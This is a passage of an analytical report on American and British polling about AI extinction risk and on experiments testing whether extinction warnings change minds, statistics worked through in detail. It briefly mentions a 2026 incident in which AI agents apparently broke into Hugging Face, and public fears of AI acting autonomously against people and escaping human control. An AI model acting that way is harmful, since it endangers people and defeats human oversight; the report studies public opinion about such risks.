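Polls are a better guide than open letters to whether halt advocacy has changed many minds, because they sample the whole population rather than only people who chose to sign. About as many Americans worried about extinction from AI in spring 2026 as in spring 2023, though fewer did in between. By autumn 2026 most Americans wanted AI development to slow down, but only a minority chose a stop when pollsters also offered a slowdown.

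### One question, six readings

The most useful evidence comes from a question that the polling company YouGov has repeated since 2023, because a change in the answers cannot come from a change in the wording. The question is how concerned people are, if at all, that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth". YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) gives the first result, from 3 April 2023. YouGov asked again that November. MarketingProfs reported the result from the end of 2024, YouGov (2025) published two more from 2025, and YouGov's *AI* (2026) contains one from spring 2026.

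| Date of survey | Very or somewhat concerned | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| 3 April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| 20 November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| 27 November to 3 December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | About 1,100 |
| 27 to 30 June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |
| 31 March to 2 April 2026 | 45% | 1,099 |

Some of these changes could be luck. Statisticians measure that luck with the standard error, which is roughly how far a sample's result typically falls from the true figure. For two simple random samples of 1,100 people, the standard error of the difference between 37% and 43% is

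√(0.37 × 0.63 / 1,100 + 0.43 × 0.57 / 1,100) ≈ 0.021,

or 2.1 percentage points. The six-point rise in the spring of 2025 is therefore about 2.9 standard errors, and chance alone would produce a gap that large only about once in 250 tries.

However, YouGov does not use simple random samples. It selects respondents from a panel of volunteers and weights their answers so that people from under-represented groups count for more. This weighting makes the results less precise. In 2026 YouGov gave a margin of error of 3.8 points, about 1.3 times that of a simple random sample of the same size. If the same factor applies to the 2025 surveys, the rise is only about 2.2 standard errors, and a difference that large would occur by chance roughly one time in 40 if opinion had not changed. Rounding adds more doubt, since the unrounded difference could be anything from five to seven points. The rise was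 probably real but is not certain.

The evidence is stronger for the earlier fall, from 43% to 36% between November 2023 and December 2024. That fall is about three standard errors, even after the same allowance for weighting. The two-point increase between June 2025 and April 2026 is too small to distinguish from chance, as is the one-point difference between the first and last readings.

The calculation also doesn't account for differences in the surveys' samples and question order. The 2023 samples represented American adults, while the later ones represented adult citizens. In April 2023 the extinction question was the last of three. In 2026 it came late in a long questionnaire, after questions about deepfakes, job losses and the use of deadly force that may have made respondents gloomier.

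### Did concern follow the campaign?

The first poll result came days after the pause letter and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay in TIME. It is unclear whether they contributed to the 46%, because there is no earlier result to compare it with and ChatGPT had already been available for four months.

Concern then fell by about ten points over 20 months. During that time the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction, Britain held the Bletchley summit and PauseAI began its protests. The campaign did not prevent the decline, though it may have slowed it.

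The campaign's next big efforts cannot explain the recovery, because concern had already reached 43% by the end of June 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares published their book in September, and the Future of Life Institute launched its call for a prohibition in October. Concern barely moved between the June 2025 and April 2026 surveys, which is the best evidence that neither effort had a large effect on national opinion. A small effect is still possible, because surveys of this size would usually not detect a change of less than about five points, and even a two-point shift would amount to several million people.

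Concern about extinction seems to rise and fall with general pessimism about AI. According to YouGov, the share of Americans who expected AI to have a negative effect on society rose from 34% in December 2024 to 47% in June 2025, while the share concerned about extinction rose from 36% to 43%. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, both figures were close to their June 2025 levels, at 46% and 45%.

Fear of job losses may help explain why the public mood soured. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) found that the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce job opportunities rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026, while the share who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% to 55%. Job fears fit the spring 2025 rise in worry about extinction less well. YouGov found that the share of workers who expected AI to cut jobs in their own industry fell from 48% in August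 2024 to 31% in June 2025, just as worry about extinction was rising again. It is not clear what caused that rise.

### Pew and Gallup

Two longer-established pollsters have tracked general attitudes to AI without mentioning extinction. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports the share of people who are more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. That share was 37% in 2021 and 38% in 2022, then jumped to 52% in 2023. It has stayed between 50% and 52% through three more years of campaigning. The jump coincided with both the spread of ChatGPT and the two open letters, so Pew's figures cannot separate their effects.

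The overall share of adults who were more concerned than excited was stable between 2023 and 2026, but it rose from 42% to 55% among those under 30 and fell from 59% to 47% among those aged 50 to 64.

Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which reports a survey with Bentley University, shows a dip like YouGov's. The share of Americans who thought AI did more harm than good fell from 40% in 2023 to 31% in 2025, then rose to 39% in 2026. Young adults' views again changed most, with the share rising from 30% in 2023 to 47% in 2026.

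Their reasons seem to concern jobs more than human survival. Pew found that 73% of adults under 30 expected AI to reduce the number of American jobs, up from 61% two years earlier. In Gallup's surveys, the figure for the same age group rose from 62% to 75% in one year. Young adults are therefore more receptive to campaigns to halt AI than they were in 2023, but probably not because of the campaigners' own warnings.

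### The position in autumn 2026

Several polls followed in September 2026, after that summer's security incidents became public and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a warning. The most detailed, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was published on September 30 and found that 38% of Americans were very concerned and 35% somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Another 25% were not so concerned or not concerned at all.

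Quinnipiac also offered four options for what American AI companies should do. Some 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until their safety could be evaluated, and 47% wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) had also found twelve days earlier that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. Most of them worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, so their opposition to a halt was not simply because they thought AI was safe.

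*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports an AP-NORC Center survey of 2,140 adults, conducted between 24 and 28 September. It found that 64% thought AI was developing too quickly, about a quarter thought the pace was right and 8% thought it was too slow. About eight in ten, including similar shares of Democrats and Republicans, thought keeping AI under human control should be a high priority for the government. Campaigners for a halt say they want human control, but people who favour testing and oversight want it too.

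Support for regulation was much broader than support for a halt. In Quinnipiac's poll, 86% backed independent safety standards for AI companies even if these slowed development, and 91% thought it important to establish guardrails. The poll also found that 74% had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies.

MIRI bases its case for a worldwide ban on the fear of systems that nobody can control, but many of those who feared for human survival may have had a different danger in mind. When Quinnipiac asked which worried people more, 52% chose humans using AI to do harm and 33% chose autonomous AI agents. Someone who mainly fears a terrorist or a hostile government with AI could reasonably prefer controls on access to a halt in development.

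People's everyday expectations of AI also barely changed despite the alarm that summer. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 53% thought AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 55% in March. If the incidents and Coxon's warning changed opinion, they probably affected people's fears for humanity more than their expectations for themselves.

### How the wording changes the answer

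The figures for fear of extinction, 45% in April 2026 and 73% in September, come from different questions, so they do not show that fear rose.

| Pollster and date | What respondents considered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| YouGov, April 2026 | How concerned they were that AI "will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | How concerned they were that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival" | 73% very or somewhat concerned |

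Something can threaten human survival without ending it, and "could potentially" is a much weaker claim than "will". The pollsters also treated uncertainty differently. In YouGov's survey, 18% answered "not sure", while only about 2% of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion. Among respondents who gave an opinion, the shares were about 54% for YouGov and 74% for Quinnipiac, so uncertainty accounts for roughly eight points of the 28-point gap. The wording, events between April and September, or both could explain the rest.

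YouGov's question does not separate people who think extinction is likely from those who think it very unlikely but are "very concerned" because it would be terrible. Pollsters get lower figures when they ask about likelihood. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a survey for the magazine The Argument in which 27% of registered voters thought AI was likely to cause human extinction.

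The numbers fall further when respondents consider AI alongside other dangers. In April 2023, YouGov followed up its first survey by asking about several possible causes of extinction, and at least four concerned more Americans than AI did. YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) let respondents pick up to three causes they thought most likely. Only 16% picked robots or AI, behind nuclear war (55%), climate change (34%), a pandemic (26%) and an asteroid (22%). Two months earlier, 43% had said they were concerned about AI causing extinction.

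In another survey, in March 2026, YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, without mentioning AI, and 41% of Americans were concerned. That was slightly lower than the 45% concerned about AI a few weeks later, even though the broader question covered AI as well as other technologies, such as nuclear weapons. The difference is within the margin of error, but many people evidently answer such questions from a general sense of unease and do not weigh particular dangers.

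Journalists' wording matters as well. On 16 September 2026, two outlets published stories that probably describe the same survey. The Express Tribune's headline was *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), and the story's summary calls that risk moderate. The progressive outlet Common Dreams used the headline *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026), though a person can see a moderate risk without fearing it.

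### Polls from campaigners and their allies

The effect of wording is just as large when pollsters ask what should be done.

| Pollster and date | Choice offered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | Support or oppose a pause on some kinds of AI research | 51% supported a pause |
| Future of Life Institute's poll, autumn 2025 | Whether superintelligence should wait until scientists agree it is safe | 64% said it should wait |
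| AP-NORC, September 2026 | Whether AI is developing too quickly, too slowly or at about the right pace | 64% said too quickly |
| Quinnipiac, September 2026 | Four options for AI companies, including stopping and slowing down | 30% chose stopping, 47% slowing down |

Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) describes the method of the Future of Life Institute's poll. The consultancy surveyed 2,000 adults online between 29 September and 5 October 2025, recruited them through text messages and a panel, and weighted the answers to match the population. The reported margin of error is 2.2 points, the figure for a simple random sample of 2,000 with no allowance for weighting. AP-NORC reports 2.9 points for a slightly larger sample, so the margin of error for the institute's poll is probably larger than reported.

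The institute has an interest in the result, but that doesn't make its poll wrong, and its 64% is compatible with Quinnipiac's 30% because they asked different questions. The institute asked about superintelligence, which does not exist yet, while Quinnipiac asked about "powerful AI systems", which people may take to include products they use. Waiting for scientists to agree also sounds less drastic than "stop". Finally, Quinnipiac let people choose a slowdown, and many of the 47% who did might also have supported a pause if asked only whether they supported or opposed one, as Rethink Priorities asked in 2023.

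The polls support the claim that most Americans do not want companies to rush into superintelligence, but not that most want to stop frontier AI. When respondents are also offered a slowdown, they prefer it to a stop by about three to two.

Similar caution applies to the 68% support reported for the Sanders–Casar bill, because the bill combines a ban, a pause and a new regulator. People who want only the regulator might well support the whole package, and there could be many of them, since Quinnipiac found 86% support for independent safety standards. The 68% is evidence that the bill does not put the public off, but it is poor evidence of how many people want each part.

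New polls on a ban may be harder to compare with the institute's because President Trump has used "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general, and some respondents may now understand the term that way.

### A growing political divide

In April 2023, Rethink Priorities found no difference between the parties in support for a pause, and YouGov found almost no difference between liberals and conservatives in fear of extinction. Liberals have since become more worried than conservatives. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, concern among liberals rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while concern among conservatives barely changed, from 45% to 44%.

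Other autumn polls show similar gaps between the parties. AP-NORC found that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too quickly. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), based on interviews from 18 to 21 September, found that 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious.

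The gap between the parties had begun to open before the summer's incidents. In March 2026, when YouGov asked about "a technology" ending the human race, 46% of Democrats and 37% of Republicans were concerned. In August 2025, though, 12% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans named AI among the three most likely causes of extinction. One reason is that 56% of Democrats used one of their three choices on climate change, compared with 12% of Republicans. The result therefore reflects how respondents ranked AI against other threats more than how much they worried about it.

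This divide offers evidence about why concern rose. The Future of Life Institute recruited conservatives such as Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, and news of the security incidents reached people of all politics. If either had driven opinion on its own, concern should have risen on both sides. The one-sided rise suggests that party politics shaped people's views. Trump has promoted the AI industry, and in AP-NORC's survey only 31% of adults approved of how he was handling AI. Advocacy may also have contributed. Liberals trust Senator Bernie Sanders, the best-known politician calling for a halt, and his speeches may have persuaded them where open letters had not.

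Liberal concern about AI makes it easier for campaigners to win over Democratic legislators, but a cause that voters associate with one party is harder to turn into law when the other party holds the White House. But conservatives have not turned against the campaign. More than four in ten still worry about extinction, and a majority of Republicans think AI is moving too fast.

### Britain

British opinion is also wary. King's College London (2026) surveyed 2,000 people aged 16 and over between 16 and 22 April. It found that 41% were afraid of AI, 48% would rather avoid technologies based on it, and only 24% thought it was positive for humanity. Yet only 26% disagreed that they would use AI in the future, so at least some people who would rather avoid it have not ruled out using it.

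YouGov's British question on extinction avoids one problem with its American one because it measures how likely people think extinction is, rather than how much the prospect upsets them. *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human* (2026) asks whether that outcome is a "realistic or unrealistic prospect". YouGov asked the question on 10 September 2026, the same week that Coxon's warning alarmed Congress.

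YouGov's *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* appeared after the same series of warnings, so worry was growing in both countries, although their campaigns were quite different. In Britain, ControlAI had concentrated on briefing members of Parliament, and no politician as famous as Sanders was leading a public campaign for a ban. Shared causes, such as the security incidents, warnings from inside the industry and daily experience of AI products, fit the growth in both countries better than any single national campaign does.

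### How much the issue matters to voters

Before the summer of 2026, the campaign's greatest weakness appeared to be that few voters saw AI as a top issue. In The Argument's poll of 3,008 registered voters, conducted between 29 May and 3 June, 27% thought AI was likely to cause human extinction, but only 6% put AI among their two most important issues. A quarter of all voters polled thought extinction was likely but did not put AI in their top two.

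Jain does not spell this out, but if 27% of voters thought extinction likely and 25% thought so but left AI out of their top two issues, only about 2% both thought extinction likely and put AI in their top two. That is about 7% of those who thought extinction likely, hardly more than the 6% of all voters who put AI in their top two. Rounding makes the exact figure unreliable, but believing that AI would probably wipe out humanity seems to have had little effect on whether people treated it as a leading political issue. The figures also imply that most voters who put AI in their top two did not expect extinction and presumably had other reasons, such as jobs.

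The poll's headline goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Voters could choose only two issues, so some who cared about extinction might still have chosen, say, prices and health care. Others may have thought extinction likely only in the distant future, or may have thought politicians could do nothing about it. But legislators who want to be re-elected focus on the issues that decide votes, and in June very few voters based their vote on extinction from AI.

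Extinction ranks low among people's worries about AI. In YouGov's April 2026 survey, 18% of respondents were very concerned about it. For the 15 other possible harms in the survey, that share ranged from 37% for the reinforcement of social biases to 63% for deepfakes, and was 45% for job losses. A campaign that warns only of extinction therefore competes with fears that more people feel strongly, which helps explain why protest organisers have added jobs, privacy and children to their appeals.

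Jain argued that a danger stays theoretical for voters until they see it in their own lives, and that opinion can then move quickly. Voters in the same poll opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, where AI was already in use. Jain also cited abortion. Polls had long shown that ending the constitutional right to it would be unpopular, but they did not show how much this would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court ended the right in 2022. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the results with Jain, worried that only a crisis would make AI matter more to voters.

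The Hugging Face break-in came about a month after the poll, and Coxon's resignation followed in September. These events probably made AI a higher priority for voters between June and November, since tens of thousands of people joined PauseAI's campaign within days and members of Congress began speaking about catastrophic risk. But people who join a campaign are the most worried, and politicians' statements are an indirect guide to voters' priorities. The main autumn polls asked how worried people were or how fast AI should develop. They did not ask voters to rank AI against issues such as prices, health care or immigration, so they cannot show how far the 6% had risen by election day.

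Even if voters had ranked AI higher, neither party would have had much advantage on the issue. In AP-NORC's September survey, 23% trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither.

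## Experiments on whether extinction warnings persuade or backfire

Experiments can isolate the effect of a warning, which polls cannot do. Those run so far suggest that a single warning makes people somewhat more worried about AI, that warnings about jobs and children motivate more people than warnings about extinction, and that talk of extinction does not reliably distract people from other harms. They provide very little evidence on whether a warning leads anyone to act.

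A campaign could do well on one of those and badly on another. A film might convince its viewers both that AI could kill them and that nobody can prevent it. A leaflet about extinction might persuade some readers, but fewer than a leaflet about unemployment would.

### Whether a warning changes belief

The best evidence comes from three online experiments that two political scientists at the University of Zurich ran in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain (Hoes and Gilardi 2025, *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*). Some participants saw five news headlines about AI as a threat to humanity, each with a short opening text. Others saw headlines about AI's present harms or its benefits, and a control group saw none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that they would differ in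 content but not in writing quality.

People who saw the existential headlines rated AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe than the control group did. The gap was 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. A gap of that size would result if about a quarter of readers moved up one point and the rest did not move. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the gap was 0.31, but it was no longer statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. People can also think AI is capable of causing a catastrophe without expecting it to cause one.

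Several other studies report larger changes, but they lack a control group. The Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to reduce threats to human survival, questioned 500 American and Dutch adults before and after they read an article or watched a video about AI causing human extinction. Their average estimate of the chance of this happening within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised the estimate by 4.8 points more than articles did.

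The Observatory also asked people to list and rank events that might cause extinction, and 40% moved AI up the list or added it. This figure is less reliable than the average because it counts only people who moved in the desired direction. If a video had no effect but half the viewers gave a slightly different answer the second time, as people often do, about a quarter of all viewers would move AI up by chance, and the figure would leave out the quarter who moved it down.

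Wilson's *Effective AI Outreach* used an even weaker method. Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, had 100 people each read one of four short texts and then asked whether it had changed their minds. Afterward, 79% said they were more concerned about catastrophe and 81% said they were more supportive of federal regulation. Wilson had not recorded their views beforehand, and 20 of the 100 were friends and relatives. People who are asked whether a warning they just read changed their minds can also easily guess which answer the author hopes for. The most successful text was a story about humans gradually losing control, but its lead over the other three could have been due to chance.

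More careful evidence comes from *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, in which Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly tested whether describing AI in human terms changes what readers think of it. To check that a single reading session could change views at all, they gave one group a "Doomsday" packet of excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks and other major harms. They excluded anyone who failed a comprehension test, which left 97 readers in this group.

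Hou and colleagues measured the strength of their evidence with Bayes factors. A Bayes factor of 10 means that the data are ten times as likely if opinion changed as if it did not. Belief that AI is good for society fell, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000, as did confidence that safety testing works, with a Bayes factor of about 37. The evidence was inconclusive on whether readers became more worried about humans losing control of AI, the central fear in the case for a halt.

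The result for society is the more trustworthy of the two changes because readers answered the same question both times. For safety testing and loss of control, Hou and colleagues asked different questions before and after, in a fixed order, so the second set may have been easier or harder to agree with. A Bayes factor also measures the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change. One can safely conclude only that the packet made readers more negative about AI in general. That fits the polls, in which fear of extinction tends to rise and fall with general pessimism about AI.

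### What a before-and-after study leaves out

A pre/post design asks the same people the same questions before and after they see a message. It cannot separate the effect of the message from other reasons for giving a different answer the second time:

observed change = effect of the message + change that would have happened anyway.

The last term is usually unknown, but in studies of warnings it is probably positive. Participants may try to please the researcher. The first survey may start them thinking about a danger they had never considered, and they may keep thinking about it whatever they read next. People who dislike a message are also more likely to drop out before the second survey. A control group answers the same questions twice without seeing the warning, so subtracting its change from the other group's would remove most of these effects.

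Greg Kestin, a physicist at Harvard, and Nate Soares of MIRI ran the Harvard event of March 2026 and wrote the study of it, which includes detailed figures. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes on the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes. Before and after the event, they asked the audience to estimate the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies went on developing it largely unimpeded.

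The average answer rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, a change of 6.4 percentage points. Imagine that Kestin and Soares had also surveyed a similar audience before and after an hour's lecture on some other subject, and that its average had risen by 2 points. The effect of the event would then be

6.4 − 2 = 4.4 points.

The 2 points are invented, because there was no such audience. The true figure might be larger, or it might be close to zero, in which case the event persuaded people about as much as it appeared to.

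Missing answers create a further problem. About 180 people attended, but Kestin and Soares could match before-and-after answers for only 89 of them. If the other 91 went home with their opinions unchanged, the average rise across the whole room was

6.4 × 89 / 180 ≈ 3.2 points,

or half the published figure. That assumption may be too harsh, since some people probably just didn't bother with a second form. It does show how much the result depends on people about whom nothing is known.

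Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 raised their estimates and 6 lowered them. Kestin and Soares calculate that their data are 3,734 times as likely if the event tended to raise estimates as if people who changed their answers were equally likely to go up or down. Chance is therefore a poor explanation, but the calculation does not rule out social pressure, since an audience that wanted to be polite to the speaker would also have moved mostly upwards. The survey's anonymity would have reduced that pressure without removing it.

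The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject. Its median estimate was about 50% before Soares spoke, while the median among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 was 5%. About 93% of the audience already agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement on extinction, compared with 70% of American voters in a July 2023 poll and about 40% of Harvard undergraduates in 2024.

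Self-selection can distort a result in either direction. People who come to hear an argument may be unusually open to it, which would exaggerate the effect. But many may already agree, which would understate it because their agreement can't rise much further. Agreement with the statement rose by three points, out of a possible seven. The 6.4-point figure therefore can't be applied to the general public.

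The change differed greatly according to how much people said they had known about the subject beforehand.

| Prior familiarity | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

This is the most encouraging part of the study for campaigners, since most of the public resembles the newcomers more than the experts. But the 60% is nine people out of 15, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 36% to 80%, and the fall among experts comes from two people. Kestin and Soares also asked about familiarity only after the event, when people whose minds had just changed might have felt that they had known little before.

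### Experts are harder to move

A separate survey supports the idea that AI specialists do not change their minds easily. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 people with research or professional experience in machine learning, 87 of whom reached the final part. Each participant read one randomly assigned passage. Three of the passages were warnings: an argument by Stuart Russell, an older essay by the computer scientist Bill Joy, and a vivid near-future scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. The fourth, a WIRED article about AI that did not mention extinction, served as a baseline.

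Experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance, and the readings had similar effects. The experts rated Russell's argument the most convincing. One participant dismissed a reading as "just the usual dramatic narrativization of events", and others objected to forecasts that extrapolate trends.

The baseline makes this a better design than the Harvard study, but the sample is small. If the 87 experts were divided evenly, about 22 read each passage, which is enough to detect a large effect but not a modest one. Some also had little room to become more concerned, since 77% had already agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks. The survey therefore shows that a few minutes' reading does not transform expert opinion, but leaves open whether it changes opinion slightly.

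Field suspects that much scepticism comes from unfamiliarity, because experts who did not know the technical terms of AI safety were less worried. Only 21% of the experts had a fair knowledge of "instrumental convergence", the idea that AI systems with very different goals would all tend to seek things like self-preservation. But worry could instead lead to familiarity, since people who are already worried have more reason to read the literature. MIRI's decision not to put much effort into persuading AI experts looks reasonable on this evidence.

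### Extinction against jobs and children

Campaigns have limited time and money, so they need to know whether a warning works better than other messages they could use. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) is the main comparison of messages. It tested 18 short messages on 1,063 Americans on 20 and 21 October 2025, with three messages on each of six themes: jobs, children, weapons of mass destruction, inequality, mental health and existential risk.

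Of the six themes, jobs came first, with children close behind. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and existential risk came last. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups. It did best among people aged 18 to 24, where it came fourth.

Philip Trippenbach and Isabella Scala work for the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. Their co-authors come from the campaign agency Blue State and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They describe extinction as a real possibility and want governments to reduce the risk, so they had no obvious reason to hope that the theme would fail. But they already favoured a strategy built on everyday harms, and their earlier research had pointed to jobs and relationships as the best themes.

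#### How the test measured mobilisation

Trippenbach and colleagues wanted to know which of 18 messages would make people most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They used maximum difference scaling. Each respondent answered 15 questions, each of which showed four of the messages, and picked the most and least compelling of the four. Respondents therefore saw each message about three times. A message that people picked as most and least compelling equally often scored around zero.

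The method ranks messages well because respondents cannot call everything important. But the ranking does not show whether even the top message made people keener to act. Nor can it show that extinction warnings put anyone off, because one theme would have to come last even if all 18 messages made people keener. The test also did not count petitions signed or letters sent, and people's guesses about what would move them to act are often wrong. Trippenbach and colleagues found a hint of this in their focus groups, where participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, because they thought it was up to them to retrain.

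Three messages per theme is also a small sample. One message, about an AI therapist that made its user doubt reality, sharply lowered the average for mental health, and without it the theme scored about zero. Three different messages might have moved existential risk in the ranking too, although probably not to the top. The date also matters, because the fieldwork took place nine months before the break-in at Hugging Face, when nobody could point to a case of AI agents attacking another company on that scale.

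#### The psychological explanation

Trippenbach and colleagues give three reasons why extinction might be a weak theme. According to terror management theory, people avoid reminders of their own death and tend to defend their existing beliefs when they can't avoid those reminders. People also underestimate exponential growth, so forecasts of rapidly self-improving AI feel unrealistic. And people remember and care about information more when they can relate it to their own lives, which is hard with an AI takeover because nobody has lived through one.

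The message test does not show which of these is right, and the researchers acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence that terror management applies to AI. Their own results are some evidence against it. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than several gentler themes, and messages about children succeeded partly because of news about teenagers who had killed themselves after talking to chatbots. The lack of a personal connection is a better explanation, because it separates the themes that did well from the one that did worst. Parents can imagine losing a child, and the researchers similarly say that nuclear weapons frightened people in the 1980s partly because many of them remembered bombed cities.

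*If trying to communicate about AI risks make it vivid* reports a similar result from an experiment in which 1,794 people in the United States, Britain and Australia each read a story about AI risk. Every story raised concern, but stories about an identifiable individual raised it more than stories about large numbers of victims, apparently because readers found them more vivid. This technique is hardest to apply to extinction, because everyone would be a victim, but a campaigner could still tell the story through one family.

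#### Evidence on the other side

In a master's dissertation at Oxford, Roniger compared the effects of frightening, hopeful and mixed appeals about existential risk on 1,200 Americans, with a control group. The frightening appeal raised people's sense of the danger most and had the clearest effect on support for a six-month pause. The hopeful appeal did more to increase support for regulation, largely because it convinced readers that regulation could work.

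This does not contradict the ranking by Trippenbach and colleagues, since Roniger tested only appeals about existential risk, not jobs. But it suggests that the best message depends on what a campaign demands. People who fear for their jobs have a reason to want retraining, taxes on automation or limits on its use, but only fear of what more powerful systems would do leads directly to the demand that nobody build them. The same mismatch between fear and demand weakens the strategy that Trippenbach and colleagues recommend, which is to mobilise people on everyday harms and use the pressure to win testing, audits, liability and whistleblower protection. Those measures might reduce the risk of catastrophe, but they all let development continue. The researchers also concede that such a campaign could stall at minor reforms such as age limits on chatbots.

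The Existential Risk Observatory, Wilson, and Kestin and Soares, who all favour extinction warnings, tested whether a warning about extinction or loss of control worked. None of them compared it with a warning about jobs or children, so their tests do not settle the ranking. A halt campaign that wants to dispute the ranking would have to run that comparison and then ask participants about a pause or a ban.

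### What a real incident adds

In the summer of 2026, the research firm Engagious came close to testing an extinction warning with and without the Hugging Face break-in. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups, in late July and in August, in which conservative and liberal men and women turned a dial to show their reaction as they heard a script. The firm was looking for the most effective case for safety rules, and its script began with present problems such as jobs and privacy, moved on to catastrophe, and ended with proposals for regulation.

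In the July script, the reason to worry about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried about it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the August groups, Engagious replaced this appeal with a plain account of the break-in, which had a "sizable persuasive effect". Most participants had not heard of the incident, and many were horrified. Participants began to mention *The Terminator* and *2001: A Space Odyssey* as if the films had become relevant.

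The comparison is only suggestive, because Engagious changed other parts of the script at the same time. The new version admitted that the danger sounded like science fiction, which may have made some doubters more receptive. The firm gives no figures for the size of the effect, and focus groups are too small to represent the country. Even so, the result suggests that the incidents and the campaigners may both have been needed to change minds in 2026. The warning had not persuaded conservatives until it mentioned the break-in, and those who had never heard of the break-in needed someone to tell them what had happened and why it mattered.

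In July, Engagious's participants supported all six proposed policies, including government testing, incident reports and a "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. A campaign for regulation may therefore not need to mention extinction. Engagious did not test a pause or a ban, and campaigns for those may need the warning.

### The claim that extinction distracts from present harms

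Critics have long argued that talk of extinction draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing, which would mean that extinction warnings do damage even when they persuade. A 2023 editorial in the journal Nature, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, said that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" and called for discussion of "actual risks" instead.

Hoes and Gilardi designed their experiments to test this claim. If it were true, people who had read headlines about extinction would have rated present harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses as less serious than the control group did. The researchers asked participants how capable AI was of causing these harms, how likely the harms were within ten years, and how great their impact would be.

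| Rating of present harms | Experiment | Effect of extinction headlines | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability, 1 to 5 | First | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| Capability, 1 to 5 | Third | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| Capability, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Second | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Second | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact, 1 to 10 | Third | +0.11 | 0.67 |

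A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted their p-values upwards because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and that many tests will produce some low p-values by chance. At the usual threshold of 0.05, the only statistically significant effect in the table is a rise in concern about present harms.

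The fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment narrowly misses that standard and is larger than any of the rises. British and American readers of extinction headlines thought present harms would matter somewhat less, as the critics predicted. The third experiment, which had more participants, did not replicate this fall. Its unadjusted p-value of 0.45 implies a standard error of about 0.15, so the data are consistent with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. A large distraction effect is therefore unlikely, but a small one is possible.

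In every group, participants rated present harms as more likely than existential ones. This agrees with YouGov's polls, in which extinction ranks low among Americans' worries about AI. Few people are so fixated on extinction that it could crowd out other concerns.

People disagree about how far the result extends. In a University of Zurich press release, Hoes said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems, which is a fair summary. The commentary *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* goes further and says that the claim of distraction "simply is not true". The experiments don't support such a strong claim, partly because of the second experiment and partly because critics are often concerned with institutions. Newspapers have limited pages and parliaments have limited days, so one subject can push another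 off the agenda even if no individual reader cares less about it. Measuring that would require records of coverage, hearings and research grants rather than a survey.

### Sharing a warning and acting on it

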